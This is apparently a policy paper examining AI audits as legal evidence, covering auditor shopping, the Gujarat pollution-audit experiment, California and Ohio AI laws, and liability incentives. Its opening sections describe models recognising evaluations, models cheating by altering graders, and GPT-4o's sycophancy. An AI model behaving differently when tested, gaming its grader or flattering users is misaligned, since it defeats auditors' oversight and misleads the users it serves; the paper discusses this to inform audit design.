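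A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had fitted the cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model can recognise a test without being deliberately programmed to do so. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of people. This does not prove that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, but an auditor can no longer assume that a model mistakes the test for real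 use.

The opposite mistake can be just as serious. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent's hacking skills on a simulated network and tells the agent that nothing on it is real, but accidentally leaves the network connected to the internet. The agent could break into a real company's computers because it believed they were part of the test.

If the same behaviour occurred in a properly sealed test, an auditor might record only a skilful attack on an imaginary target. A model may behave better when a situation looks like a test, or worse when nothing appears to be at stake, so its conduct under test is an uncertain guide to its conduct elsewhere. A jury would need an expert to explain whether the test is likely to overstate or understate the danger, and the expert may not know.

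An audit's sample of a model's behavior is uncertain, and updates also make it outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company wrote that its standard tests had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. An audit from that March would have described a model that users no longer had, and an audit that reran the company's own tests in April would also have missed the problem. If a developer changes its assistant every two weeks and commissions an audit once a year, people use the audited version for only two weeks of that year.

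An audit of a developer's internal controls stays current longer than an audit of a model, because a company changes its procedures less often than its models. But it provides little information about any one model. Suppose a developer sells two models, and a tester tries each on tasks where it could cheat, for example by altering the program that grades its work. The first model cheats in 5% of runs and the second in 40%.

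A yearly audit of the developer's controls could easily cover both models, and a court could not learn from the report that one cheated eight times as often as the other. The developer may have improved its methods between the two, which would give an auditor reason to think well of its procedures but would not help someone injured by the worse model.

Brundage and colleagues warn against the reverse error of judging a whole organisation by tests of one model. They argue that risk comes from a company's hardware and governance as well as its software, and that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. They are right about dangers such as model theft. In a lawsuit over one bad answer, however, the more likely error is to accept a good report on the organisation in place of evidence about the answer.

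A comparison of the two models' cheating rates would be more useful to a plaintiff or defendant than the audit of controls, because it measures how the models behave. But if the tester published the tasks and courts or customers came to care about the score, a developer could train its model on similar scenarios until the score improved. The model might still cheat on tasks that look different.

### Paying for results

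The obvious remedy is to give developers credit for reducing harmful outcomes and none for following procedures. In the example of the $4 million budget, the developer spent too much on visible work because that work alone decided whether it passed. Suppose the auditor could measure danger directly, so that the developer passed 90% of the time with the safest split and 40% of the time with $3 million of visible work. Even if a pass ended the lawsuit, expected liability would then be $0.2 million for the safest split and $1.65 million for the other, so the developer would have no reason to move money from the safest split into visible work.

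For common harms, an auditor can come close to this. It can draw a sample of real conversations about medicines, with names removed, and have pharmacists judge the answers. It can also question the public version of the assistant through ordinary accounts, without identifying itself to the developer or the model. Researchers first noticed the Volkswagen problem in a similar way, by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should define their own measures instead of confirming ones the company chose, and should protect their criteria against gaming.

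Measuring outcomes can still distort what developers do if the measure covers only part of what matters. An assistant that refused every question about medicines would never give an unsafe answer about them, but its users would turn to worse sources. So auditors would also have to count unhelpful refusals.

Complaint counts are even riskier to rely on. A harassment procedure that nobody dares to use records no complaints, whereas the confidential office that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up in 1973 was receiving 500 a year by the early 1980s, according to Dobbin and Kalev. A court that treated few complaints as a sign of safety would have judged the unused procedure to be better. For the rarest and worst dangers, there are no outcomes to count, so an auditor has to rely on procedures and tests.

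### Keeping the evidence current

Continued monitoring deals with the problem of updates, and Brundage and colleagues suggest basing its frequency on what the auditor is examining. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an occasional deep assessment is enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Automated checks should run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as the model's responses and the settings around it.

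Much of this monitoring is affordable. Once an auditor has written a set of drug questions and a way of marking the answers, rerunning the test after every update takes little work, but repeating staff interviews every fortnight would be impractical. Monitoring therefore favours whatever a computer can check, and the audit could drift back towards the easily measured work that caused the problem. The periodic assessments have to count heavily to prevent that.

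The first draft of California's SB 813 required each certifying body to state the scope and duration of its certificates, including the technical thresholds at which an update would need a new one, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The enacted clause has no such requirement, but a judge could impose a similar one by admitting an audit only if the developer shows that the auditor tested the system that injured the plaintiff, or that the same tests gave similar results on the later version. This burden would not be unfair, because the developer holds the records needed to meet it.

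### Credit only for the risk audited

The law could also give a developer credit only in suits over the danger that the auditor examined, as Ohio's bill would require. In the budget example, suppose the 10% chance of an accident consists of 3 percentage points from bad drug advice, which the audit covers and visible work reduces, and 7 points from everything else, which only unseen work reduces. Under this rule, a pass ends lawsuits over drug advice and has no effect on others.

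The developer's expected liability is $1.85 million with the safest split, $1.90 million with equal amounts of visible and unseen work, and $3.5 million with everything in visible work. The developer therefore keeps the safest split, even though a pass ends the suits it applies to. Neglecting the unaudited risks is expensive again because the certificate doesn't protect the developer when those risks cause harm.

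Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A court cannot split a developer this way, but it could give an audit heavy weight on the risks that auditors can measure well and let a jury judge the other risks on ordinary evidence.

The limit does not stop developers from gaming the audit of a covered risk. A developer could still perfect its model's answers to the auditor's drug questions while neglecting users who forget to mention that they take warfarin. It would also prefer audits of the risks it already handles well. Judges would have to reject broad descriptions of what an audit covered, and the harassment cases suggest they might not always do so.

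Narrow credit also gives developers less reason to join voluntary schemes. In the example, a certificate that ended every lawsuit would save the developer $2 million a year compared with having no audit, while one limited to drug advice would save it only $150,000. If the audit cost more than that, the developer would not buy it just for its value in court.

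## Choosing a lenient auditor

A developer that buys an audit usually chooses the auditor, just as companies hire their own accountants and factories hire the inspectors who certify them. It can therefore improve its chance of passing without spending anything on safety, by looking for an auditor who will approve what it already does.

### How a developer gets a better report

The simplest method is to ask several auditors and publish only the best report. Suppose each auditor passes only 5% of careless developers, and the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. A careless developer that tries three auditors has a 14% chance of at least one pass, and one that tries four has a 19% chance. If careful developers shop around too, nearly all of them pass. In the worked example, audit evidence then strengthens the incentive for care only if careless developers pass less than about 17% of the time, which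 is no longer true once they try four auditors. If each auditor passes 20% of careless developers, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one pass, close to the 90% careless pass rate at which carelessness became cheaper than care.

A careless developer also has little reason to stop after one failure. In the example, an audit with a 5% chance of a pass is worth $175,000 to the developer, and after a failure the next audit is worth the same amount. If an audit costs less than that, the developer has an incentive to keep buying audits until it passes. Repeated attempts would help less in practice, because real auditors often find the same fault. Still, strict auditing alone does not prevent shopping if audits are cheap and failures stay secret.

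A developer can also replace an auditor who gives a bad report. It may never need to, because an auditor who expects a $600,000 fee every year for five years could lose $3 million by being strict. The auditor can be lenient without lying, by reading ambiguous evidence generously, leaving a difficult question out of the scope, or accepting a promise to fix a fault later. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI take little or no payment, but they still face some of this pressure because they need the company's permission to return.

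Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, developed subtler versions of this practice. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) describes how a company that disliked a proposed rating could pay the agency a "break-up fee", after which the agency might never publish the rating. Agencies also sold advice on how they would rate a planned transaction, so a client could learn the likely result before deciding whether to request an official rating. An AI developer could similarly buy a private "readiness review" before deciding whether to commission a formal audit.

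### What buyers can infer

Shopping for a lenient certifier matters less if everyone knows which certifiers are lenient. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study the owner of something, such as a technical standard, that users won't adopt without an outsider's endorsement. Certifiers differ in how much they favour the owner's interests over quality for users. The owner picks one, which examines the offering and may demand changes to its price or features before deciding whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval is more persuasive.

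As an example with invented numbers, suppose a product's value to users is its known appeal plus a hidden quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10. If the known appeal is −3, nobody adopts the product without an endorsement. A certifier that cared only about users would endorse it when the hidden quality was above 3, which happens 35% of the time. The owner instead chooses a certifier that endorses it when the hidden quality is above −4, which happens 70% of the time. The average hidden quality of endorsed products is then +3, so users just break even, and they adopt.

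If the known appeal is −1, the owner can use a certifier that approves 90% of the time. This matches the result in Lerner and Tirole's model that owners take more attractive offerings to friendlier certifiers. A developer with a good reputation might choose a lenient auditor because people will believe the report anyway. Users in the example allow for the certifier's bias, so they are not fooled, but the owner's choice of certifier leaves them with no benefit from the certificate on average.

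Hidden failures make the inference harder. In the model by Farhi and colleagues, a seller can apply to a demanding certifier that does not reveal rejections and, if it fails, move on to an easier one. A buyer who sees only the easier certificate has to allow for this. If *ρ* is the share of good products, *x* the share of sellers who try the demanding certifier first, and *d* the chance that a rejection leaks out, the buyer should believe that a product with no known rejection is good with probability

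(1 − *x*)*ρ* / [1 − *x* + *x*(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *d*)]

If half of products are good, half of sellers try the demanding certifier first, and failed attempts stay secret, then one in three products with the easier certificate is good, instead of one in two. The easier certificate is worth less because it also covers products that the demanding certifier rejected.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro consider buyers who do not make such allowances. Some investors in their model are sophisticated and others take ratings at face value. An agency inflates the rating of a bad investment if its fee exceeds the damage it expects to its reputation when the investment fails. It inflates more readily when more investors are trusting, and in booms, when failure is less likely. Adding a competing agency can make the market less efficient, because the issuer can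 then buy only the more favourable rating. They suggest requiring issuers to pay before they learn the rating and agencies to disclose every rating they produce. Both are needed, because an issuer that has paid in advance may still hide a bad result.

### Whether a court would see through it

The judges who credited employers' harassment policies without examining them behaved like the trusting investors. A jury that hears "an independent auditor approved this system" may also accept the audit without examining it, especially if the state has designated the auditor. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) warned that the designation can itself convey credibility to courts.

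But jurors in a contested trial have help that investors lacked, because the plaintiff's lawyer can ask the auditor how many developers it has failed and how much of its income comes from the defendant. In discovery, she can also demand the names of other auditors the developer approached, along with their reports. One unpublished failed audit would probably hurt the developer more than having no audit, because it would look like concealment. A developer that expects a well-funded opponent therefore has some reason not to shop for a lenient auditor.

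That protection is weaker in smaller cases. A lawyer negotiating an early settlement over a stomach haemorrhage may have only the certificate, and finding out whether the auditor is lenient costs money. The auditor's record may not help much even if she gets it. An auditor that has passed all five of its clients could be lenient, but a good auditor that passes 90% of careful developers would also pass all five clients 59% of the time if they were careful.

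The law can also prevent jurors from discounting an audit from an auditor they know is lenient. California's clause lets jurors ignore an audit if they learn that the auditor passes everyone. Ohio's presumption, however, would apply if any licensed IVO had verified the system for the relevant risk. The auditor's leniency is not a ground for rebutting it, so the court would have to treat the most lenient licensed IVO like the strictest. Developers therefore gain most from choosing a lenient auditor under rules that give a certificate a fixed legal weight.

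### Car inspections and company accounts

Vehicle emissions testing suggests that customers who want a pass and can choose their tester favour lenient ones. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates, and a facility that failed a car was more likely to lose the customer if there were rivals nearby. Because the state restricted prices, facilities had fewer legitimate ways to compete. The study could not directly observe whether a particular pass was false, but cleaner cars seem an unlikely explanation for the higher pass rates in areas with more competition.

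Passing one dirty car does little visible harm, but an auditor who approves a dangerous AI system may face a scandal. Company accounts offer a closer comparison, since an accounting firm can lose its reputation over one bad client. Early research on opinion shopping found that companies often changed accountants after a critical report, but that their new reports were no better. Clive Lennox argued in 2000 that comparing old and new reports was the wrong test, because a company in trouble might get a bad report from any accountant. Using British data, Lennox estimated what report each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about switching. Companies would have received bad reports more often, which suggests that they were shopping successfully. This result depends on how well the statistical model predicts the reports companies would have received.

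Nathan Newton, Julie Persellin and colleagues (2016) found similar signs of companies choosing lenient auditors in American audits of internal controls over financial reporting, mainly where accounting firms competed more. These audits are the nearest equivalent to the audits of internal controls that California's AI laws cover.

Regulators have limited opinion shopping through disclosure rules. An American public company that changes its auditor must report the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. Three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported a stronger measure, requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after the Enron scandal.

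### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to stop auditors from pleasing their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Most of these plants chose and paid a private firm to do it. The formal safeguards looked strong. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The state's pollution board could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

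A plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They placed about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

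- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit;
- staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched these back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

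The other plants kept the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of them met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their boilers, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of particulate readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of back-check readings. Inventing a result just under the limit saves the cost of measuring and is less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

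Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems. These firms reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The published figures also suggest that, if auditors seldom failed a clean reading, they passed roughly 65% of the readings that broke the limit under the old system and 14% under the new one. In the worked example, a careless pass rate of 65% would make audit evidence harmful, while a rate of 14% would make it slightly helpful. The thresholds in that example come from invented costs, so the comparison shows only that the choice of auditor can matter as much as the legal weight of the audit.

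About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the board reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Those penalties were a credible threat, since the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

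Some false reporting remained under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay the auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business. A low fee would not cover the cost of the measurements.

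A state could copy much of this for tests of an AI assistant's medical answers. It could assign the auditor, pay it from a levy on developers, and have a second team test the same version of the model with new questions. Back-checks are harder for an audit of internal controls, because two competent auditors can disagree about whether a safety team has enough authority. A second team could at least repeat some interviews and check that the records exist.

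The larger obstacle is that Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit, while AI developers in California and Ohio could decline. A careless developer that drew a strict auditor would go without a certificate. That is acceptable if the purpose is to stop careless developers from using audits in court, but it would not reduce the harm they cause unless going without a certificate also put them at a disadvantage.

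### California's independence rules

California's SB 813 addresses the crudest form of influence, which is paying for a favorable result. Under the text on GovBuddy, an IVO may accept payment from the developer "at reasonable market rates", but not if any of it depends on the result. The state agency must also consider whether the IVO manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control.

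This would not remove the incentive to keep a client, which does not depend on the contract's terms. Market rates are not much of a safeguard either. In Gujarat, the market rate was too low to pay for an honest audit because plants wanted favourable reports and had no reason to pay for accuracy. A minimum fee or a minimum number of hours would have helped more than a rule against excessive fees, which would not have addressed this problem.

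Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, but only on its standards and methods, changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and changes to its application. It does not have to report how many developers it audited, how many it failed, or how many ended an audit early. A careless developer could therefore fail with three IVOs and pass with a fourth without any of the four reporting it. The agency must have procedures for considering whether to suspend an IVO over conflicts of interest or material misrepresentations, but it would have trouble identifying a lenient IVO from these reports.

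BSA found that SB 813 doesn't require minimum qualifications such as experience, recognised accreditation and independently validated methods. A developer could avoid even the bill's existing rules by hiring a firm that isn't an IVO, since the clause on lawsuits also covers that firm's audits.

A companion law, AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, goes further. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit, the kind that examines internal controls, without registering. Registered auditors may not:

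- have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count;
- evaluate their own work, such as controls they designed for the developer;
- assign someone to audit work for which that person was materially responsible as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months;
- retaliate against staff who report misconduct.

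The law also restricts an individual auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft banned accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not include that ban. An auditor who hopes to work for a rich AI company can therefore give it a generous report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The audit report must describe the audit's scope, the evidence for its results, possible remedies for each deficiency and anything the auditor could not assess. This would greatly help a jury, but the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law doesn't require either to publish it. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years, so a plaintiff who knows which auditors the developer used can try to obtain those records. The public can report misconduct, but may not know about an audit that the developer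 kept secret.

The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules are exempt from several of the requirements, and the state accountancy board investigates them instead. Auditors don't have to pass a test of competence to register. The registry also doesn't cover audits that only test a model's behaviour, unless they assess controls that state law requires, so the developer of the drug assistant could have an unregistered firm test the assistant's medical answers. SB 813 takes effect two years before the registry has to open, so in the meantime developers will be able to use audits in court without any of these rules applying.

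The state could close much of the gap by requiring auditors to register each audit before it begins and record how it ended, including whether the developer cancelled it. Medical journals introduced a similar requirement for clinical trials because drug companies were publishing the favourable ones and withholding the rest. A court could then refuse to credit an audit unless the developer disclosed all its recent audits of the same risk.

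### Threatening the auditor's licence

Ohio's bill and Ball's proposal rely more on punishing lenient auditors. Under the Ohio bill, an IVO loses its licence when a system it verified causes the harm it was meant to prevent, even if the IVO was careful. This is a strong threat when the danger is rare, but it makes little sense when the danger is common. Even an assistant that gets 99.9% of drug questions right will injure someone, so an excellent IVO would soon lose its licence. The attorney general would constantly have to use the exception that gives an IVO a chance to fix the problem, and a lenient IVO would not fear a penalty that officials routinely waive.

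The bill requires IVOs to report the combined results of their assessments every year, list the systems they verified, and say whether developers made the corrections they prescribed. Officials could compare approval rates and ask why one IVO approves nearly everyone. But combined results don't identify the developers who failed, so a developer could still fail with one IVO and then pass with another.

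The bill also lets an IVO change its requirements as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to object. The changes are supposed to improve the IVO's work, but an IVO could attract clients by easing its standards, and those clients would have the presumption for injuries that occurred in the meantime.

Ball proposes that if the government revoked a private certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency, because another client's accident could expose the careful developer to lawsuits too. The government would also audit each certifier periodically. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose its protection even if its certifier kept its licence.

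How well this works depends on how quickly a developer can find another certifier. In the worked example, a careless developer gains about $2.45 million a year by moving from a certifier that passes 20% of careless developers to one that passes 90%. Suppose the lenient certifier has five careless clients, each with a 10% chance of an accident in a year, and loses its licence if any of them has one. Each year there is then a 41% chance that all five lose their protection. If they can find a new certifier within three months, each has an expected loss of only about $0.3 million a year. The lenient certifier would stop being worthwhile only if they went without protection for about two years after each revocation.

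The government might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. If most of the industry used one certifier, revoking its licence would expose all its clients to liability at once, including the careful ones. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four large accounting firms, and prosecutors have since had to consider how losing another would affect every company that needs an audit. Limiting each certifier's market share would make the threat of revocation more believable.

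Ball also recognises that certifiers will need people with industry experience, some of whom may still own shares in AI companies. The proposal's options include making staff sell their shares, keeping people with recent industry jobs off certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These measures address individuals' conflicts of interest, but the certifier would still depend on fees from the companies it judges.

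### The case for competition

Ball wants several certifiers because competition should lower costs and lead to better methods. One certifier might automate the writing of new tests, another might use AI agents to monitor developers continuously, and a third might specialise in open models, which anyone can download and modify. A single official auditor would have little reason to try any of this. It would also miss the same problems at every developer, and a small developer would have no alternative if the auditor's requirements became too expensive.

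Some theory supports leaving firms some choice of auditor. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on an owner's choice of certifier when the offering is mildly attractive to users, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when the offering is more attractive. But the users in their model decide for themselves whether to trust the certifier, and they bear the consequences of a bad choice. The woman with the haemorrhage had no say in who audited the assistant and probably did not know it had been audited.

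Competing auditors will find ways to give developers what they want, including audits that are quick, cheap and don't disrupt their work. Some developers will also pay for accuracy because they want to find dangerous faults before their customers do, but a developer that wants only the certificate will pay for leniency. So competition should improve audit methods if someone other than the developer chooses the auditor. The state could assign more work to auditors whose results best match the back-checks, or let liability insurers choose the auditors. Either approach would keep the variety that Ball values.

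### Suing a careless certifier

An injured person may be able to sue the auditor as well as the developer. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a firm that carelessly performs a service for a client can be liable for physical harm this causes to other people, if it should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect them. The victim must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the firm had taken over a duty the client owed her, or that she or the client relied on the firm's work. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had helped persuade her to buy them.

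Courts are less generous to people who only lose money than to people who are physically injured. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an accountant who carelessly audits a company's books generally owes no duty of care to outside investors, though people the report was meant to influence may sue for negligent misrepresentation. One reason was that a single mistake could make an accountant liable for far more than their share of the blame. That reasoning would probably protect an AI auditor from claims by businesses that lost money through a faulty model, but not necessarily from claims by people the model physically injured.

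She would still have a difficult case. She had never seen the certificate, so she could not have relied on it. She would have to show that the developer had relied on it, for example by cancelling its own drug tests because the auditor had approved the assistant. She would also have to show that a careful audit would have prevented the injury. The auditor could reply that if it had refused the certificate, the developer would have gone to another auditor or released the assistant without a certificate. That reply is more plausible when developers can easily shop for auditors, which makes it harder to hold any one auditor responsible.

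Neither California law expressly lets injured people sue an auditor, so these ordinary rules would apply. Ohio's bill could make it harder to hold an auditor liable. Its presumption against liability protects "the defendant" in any civil action over an injury caused by a verified AI system. Read literally, this would let an IVO sued for verifying a system carelessly use its own certificate as a defense. A court might well reject that reading, since most of the grounds for rebutting the presumption concern what a defendant told the IVO.

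The economic case for holding auditors liable is that it gives them a financial reason to be strict. In the worked example, passing the audit saves a careless developer $3.5 million a year in expected compensation to victims. If the auditor had to pay victims that amount whenever it carelessly passed a careless developer, it would have to charge such a developer at least $3.5 million extra, which would cancel the saving. A careful auditor would pay nothing when it passed a careful developer, so it could charge that developer an ordinary fee.

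An auditor's liability also matters when the developer has no money to pay damages. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and went bankrupt after regulators discovered it in 2010. Many women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified the company's quality system. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. It left compensation largely to national law, and a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The certification covered the manufacturer's system of controls, as many AI audits do, and the manufacturer hid the relevant facts from the certifier.

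However, many AI auditors are small nonprofits that could not pay the damages from a serious accident. Liability for more than they own would do little more to deter them, and the threat of lawsuits might drive them out of the field, leaving large firms that know more about defending lawsuits than about AI. Auditors who stayed might refuse the risky clients that most need auditing, or fill their reports with qualifications. They might also follow a standard checklist because it is easier to defend in court than an unusual investigation. And because auditors depend on developers for access, they could end up paying for faults that a developer concealed.

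A narrower rule would meet some of these objections. The law could make an auditor liable if it failed to do the work its report described or left out a serious fault it had found, and cap its liability at a multiple of its fee. An honest mistake could not ruin the auditor, and it would have no reason to avoid difficult clients. But the rule would not cover an auditor that agreed to do very little work and did what it had agreed to.

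## Whether developers look for problems that plaintiffs could use

An honest audit or internal test that finds a fault creates a legal risk for the developer, because plaintiffs can use it as evidence. In the suit over the stomach haemorrhage, the plaintiff's best evidence is a test in which the developer's own engineers found unsafe advice in 2% of answers about combining drugs. Without it, her lawyers would have to prove what such a test would have shown. A developer that expects lawsuits may therefore commission no audit, have lawyers control the work, or ask to hear the findings by telephone.

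### What a developer gains by not knowing

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied a firm that does not know whether its activity is dangerous and can pay a fixed cost to find out, for example by running more laboratory tests. Whether the firm pays for this information depends on the liability rule.

Suppose an assistant has a one in five chance of a serious fault in its medical answers, which would do $10 million of harm in a year. A $2 million repair would reduce that harm to $2 million, and a $0.5 million test would reveal whether the fault exists. Without the test, the developer should not make the repair, because it would prevent only $1.6 million of harm on average. The expected cost to everyone is $2 million. If the developer tests, and repairs only when it finds the fault, the expected cost falls to $1.3 million, so the test is worth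 buying.

| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | Developer's expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.0m | $1.3m |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | $0 | $0.9m |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | $2.0m | $0.9m |

If a court judges the developer only by what it knew, the developer can avoid liability by skipping the test, and its users bear $2 million of harm. *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) summarises Shavell's finding that strict liability gives the firm the right incentive both to learn and to take care. A negligence standard also does this if it is based on the knowledge the firm ought to have acquired, but not if it is based on the firm's actual knowledge.

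Judging a developer by hindsight can cause the opposite error, too much testing. If the test cost $1.4 million, it would not be worth buying, because it would raise everyone's total expected cost to $2.2 million. But a developer liable for any undiscovered fault would still buy it, since testing and repairing would cost the developer $1.8 million and doing nothing would cost it $2 million. The test is worth more to the developer than to society because a developer that repairs the fault escapes liability for the harm that remains.

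Under American negligence law, liability depends on what a defendant knew or should have known. This is close to the best rule in the table, but it is difficult to prove what a developer should have known. If plaintiffs could prove that an untested developer should have known of the fault only 40% of the time, skipping the test would cost the developer $0.8 million and buying it would cost $0.9 million. Testing would be worthwhile only if plaintiffs succeeded at least 45% of the time. If the test record also helped plaintiffs win half of their suits over the harm that remains after a repair, that threshold would rise to 55%.

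Knowledge can also increase damages. California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety, among other grounds, and this is much easier to prove against a company that read a warning than against one that never looked. Ohio's AI bill would strengthen the incentive not to look, because several ways of overcoming its presumption depend on what the developer knew, such as showing that it failed to disclose a known weakness. A verified developer that tested very little would have few weaknesses to disclose. Unless its auditor insisted on more testing, it would be close to the position in the second row of the table.

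Insurance can give firms a reason not to investigate their risks, even when investigating is free. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) models firms that dislike risk and do not know whether an accident would do small or large damage. A firm that stays ignorant can insure at the average price, while one that investigates may learn that its accidents would do large damage and have to pay more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that insurers usually renew policies every year and can raise premiums after claims, so insurance does not completely remove the incentive to take care.

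Some dangers appear only after release, and Goeschl and Pfrommer argue that this can justify a negligence rule. In their model, society learns whether a technology is harmful only if enough people use it, and strict liability may discourage that use. A suitable negligence standard lets the most valuable uses go ahead while everyone learns from the results. This argument is weaker for AI assistants, because it assumes that the public can see the harm. The developer holds the conversation logs, and a patient may never connect a haemorrhage with an assistant's answer she read a week earlier. The developer could learn more from her injury than the public could, but only if it chose to investigate.

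### What lawyers did to reports on data breaches

The best evidence on how fear of lawsuits affects safety investigations comes from cybersecurity. After a data breach, companies usually hire specialists to find out how the intruders got in. Attorney-client privilege can protect this work if its purpose is to help a lawyer give legal advice. A related rule, work-product immunity, protects documents a company prepares because it expects litigation.

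*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Many lawyers blamed recent court rulings, especially one in 2020 that made Capital One hand over its investigators' report. The court ruled this way partly because the bank had shared the report with its board and dozens of technical staff. One lawyer said about three-quarters of cases produced written reports before that ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards.

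When investigators did write a report, lawyers shaped its wording. One lawyer told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several objected to written recommendations, because a client that followed only three of nine might later suffer a breach that one of the others would have prevented. The investigators thought this damaged security, because staff who had heard the advice left the company and IT departments had no document to show managers when they asked for money. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so companies kept worse records of the failures they most needed to learn from.

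A security assessment done before any breach is a closer parallel to a safety audit. Courts rarely protect these assessments from disclosure, because routine testing is not legal advice and a company can't reasonably expect litigation over a failure that has not happened. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court did not allow it, even though lawyers had supervised the work.

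Lawyers responded by removing dramatic language and unrealistic deadlines from the assessments, and one told the assessors to leave an alarming report in draft. But most interviewees thought the risk that companies would avoid testing was "more theoretical rather than real", because preventing a breach mattered far more to a company than the small chance that an assessment would hurt it in court.

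This is only partly reassuring for AI. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. They also spoke mostly to people whom companies had hired, so they would have heard less about companies that never looked for problems. In addition, a company that has a data breach directly loses business and pays for repairs. When an AI assistant gives bad advice about ibuprofen, the user is harmed, and the developer may lose nothing unless the user sues. Developers therefore have less reason than the companies in the study to test despite the legal risk.

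Lawyers can sometimes keep an early assessment secret. In a suit against the restaurant chain Arby's, a court ruled that communications between the company's lawyers and a consultant they had hired solely to help them assess its compliance with a payment card security standard were protected from disclosure. An AI developer could commission a similar private review through its lawyers, learn which faults an auditor would find, and then hire another firm for the audit it planned to show the jury. The private review could improve safety if the developer fixed the faults, but it could also help the developer keep the later audit away from them.

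### Meta's research on young users

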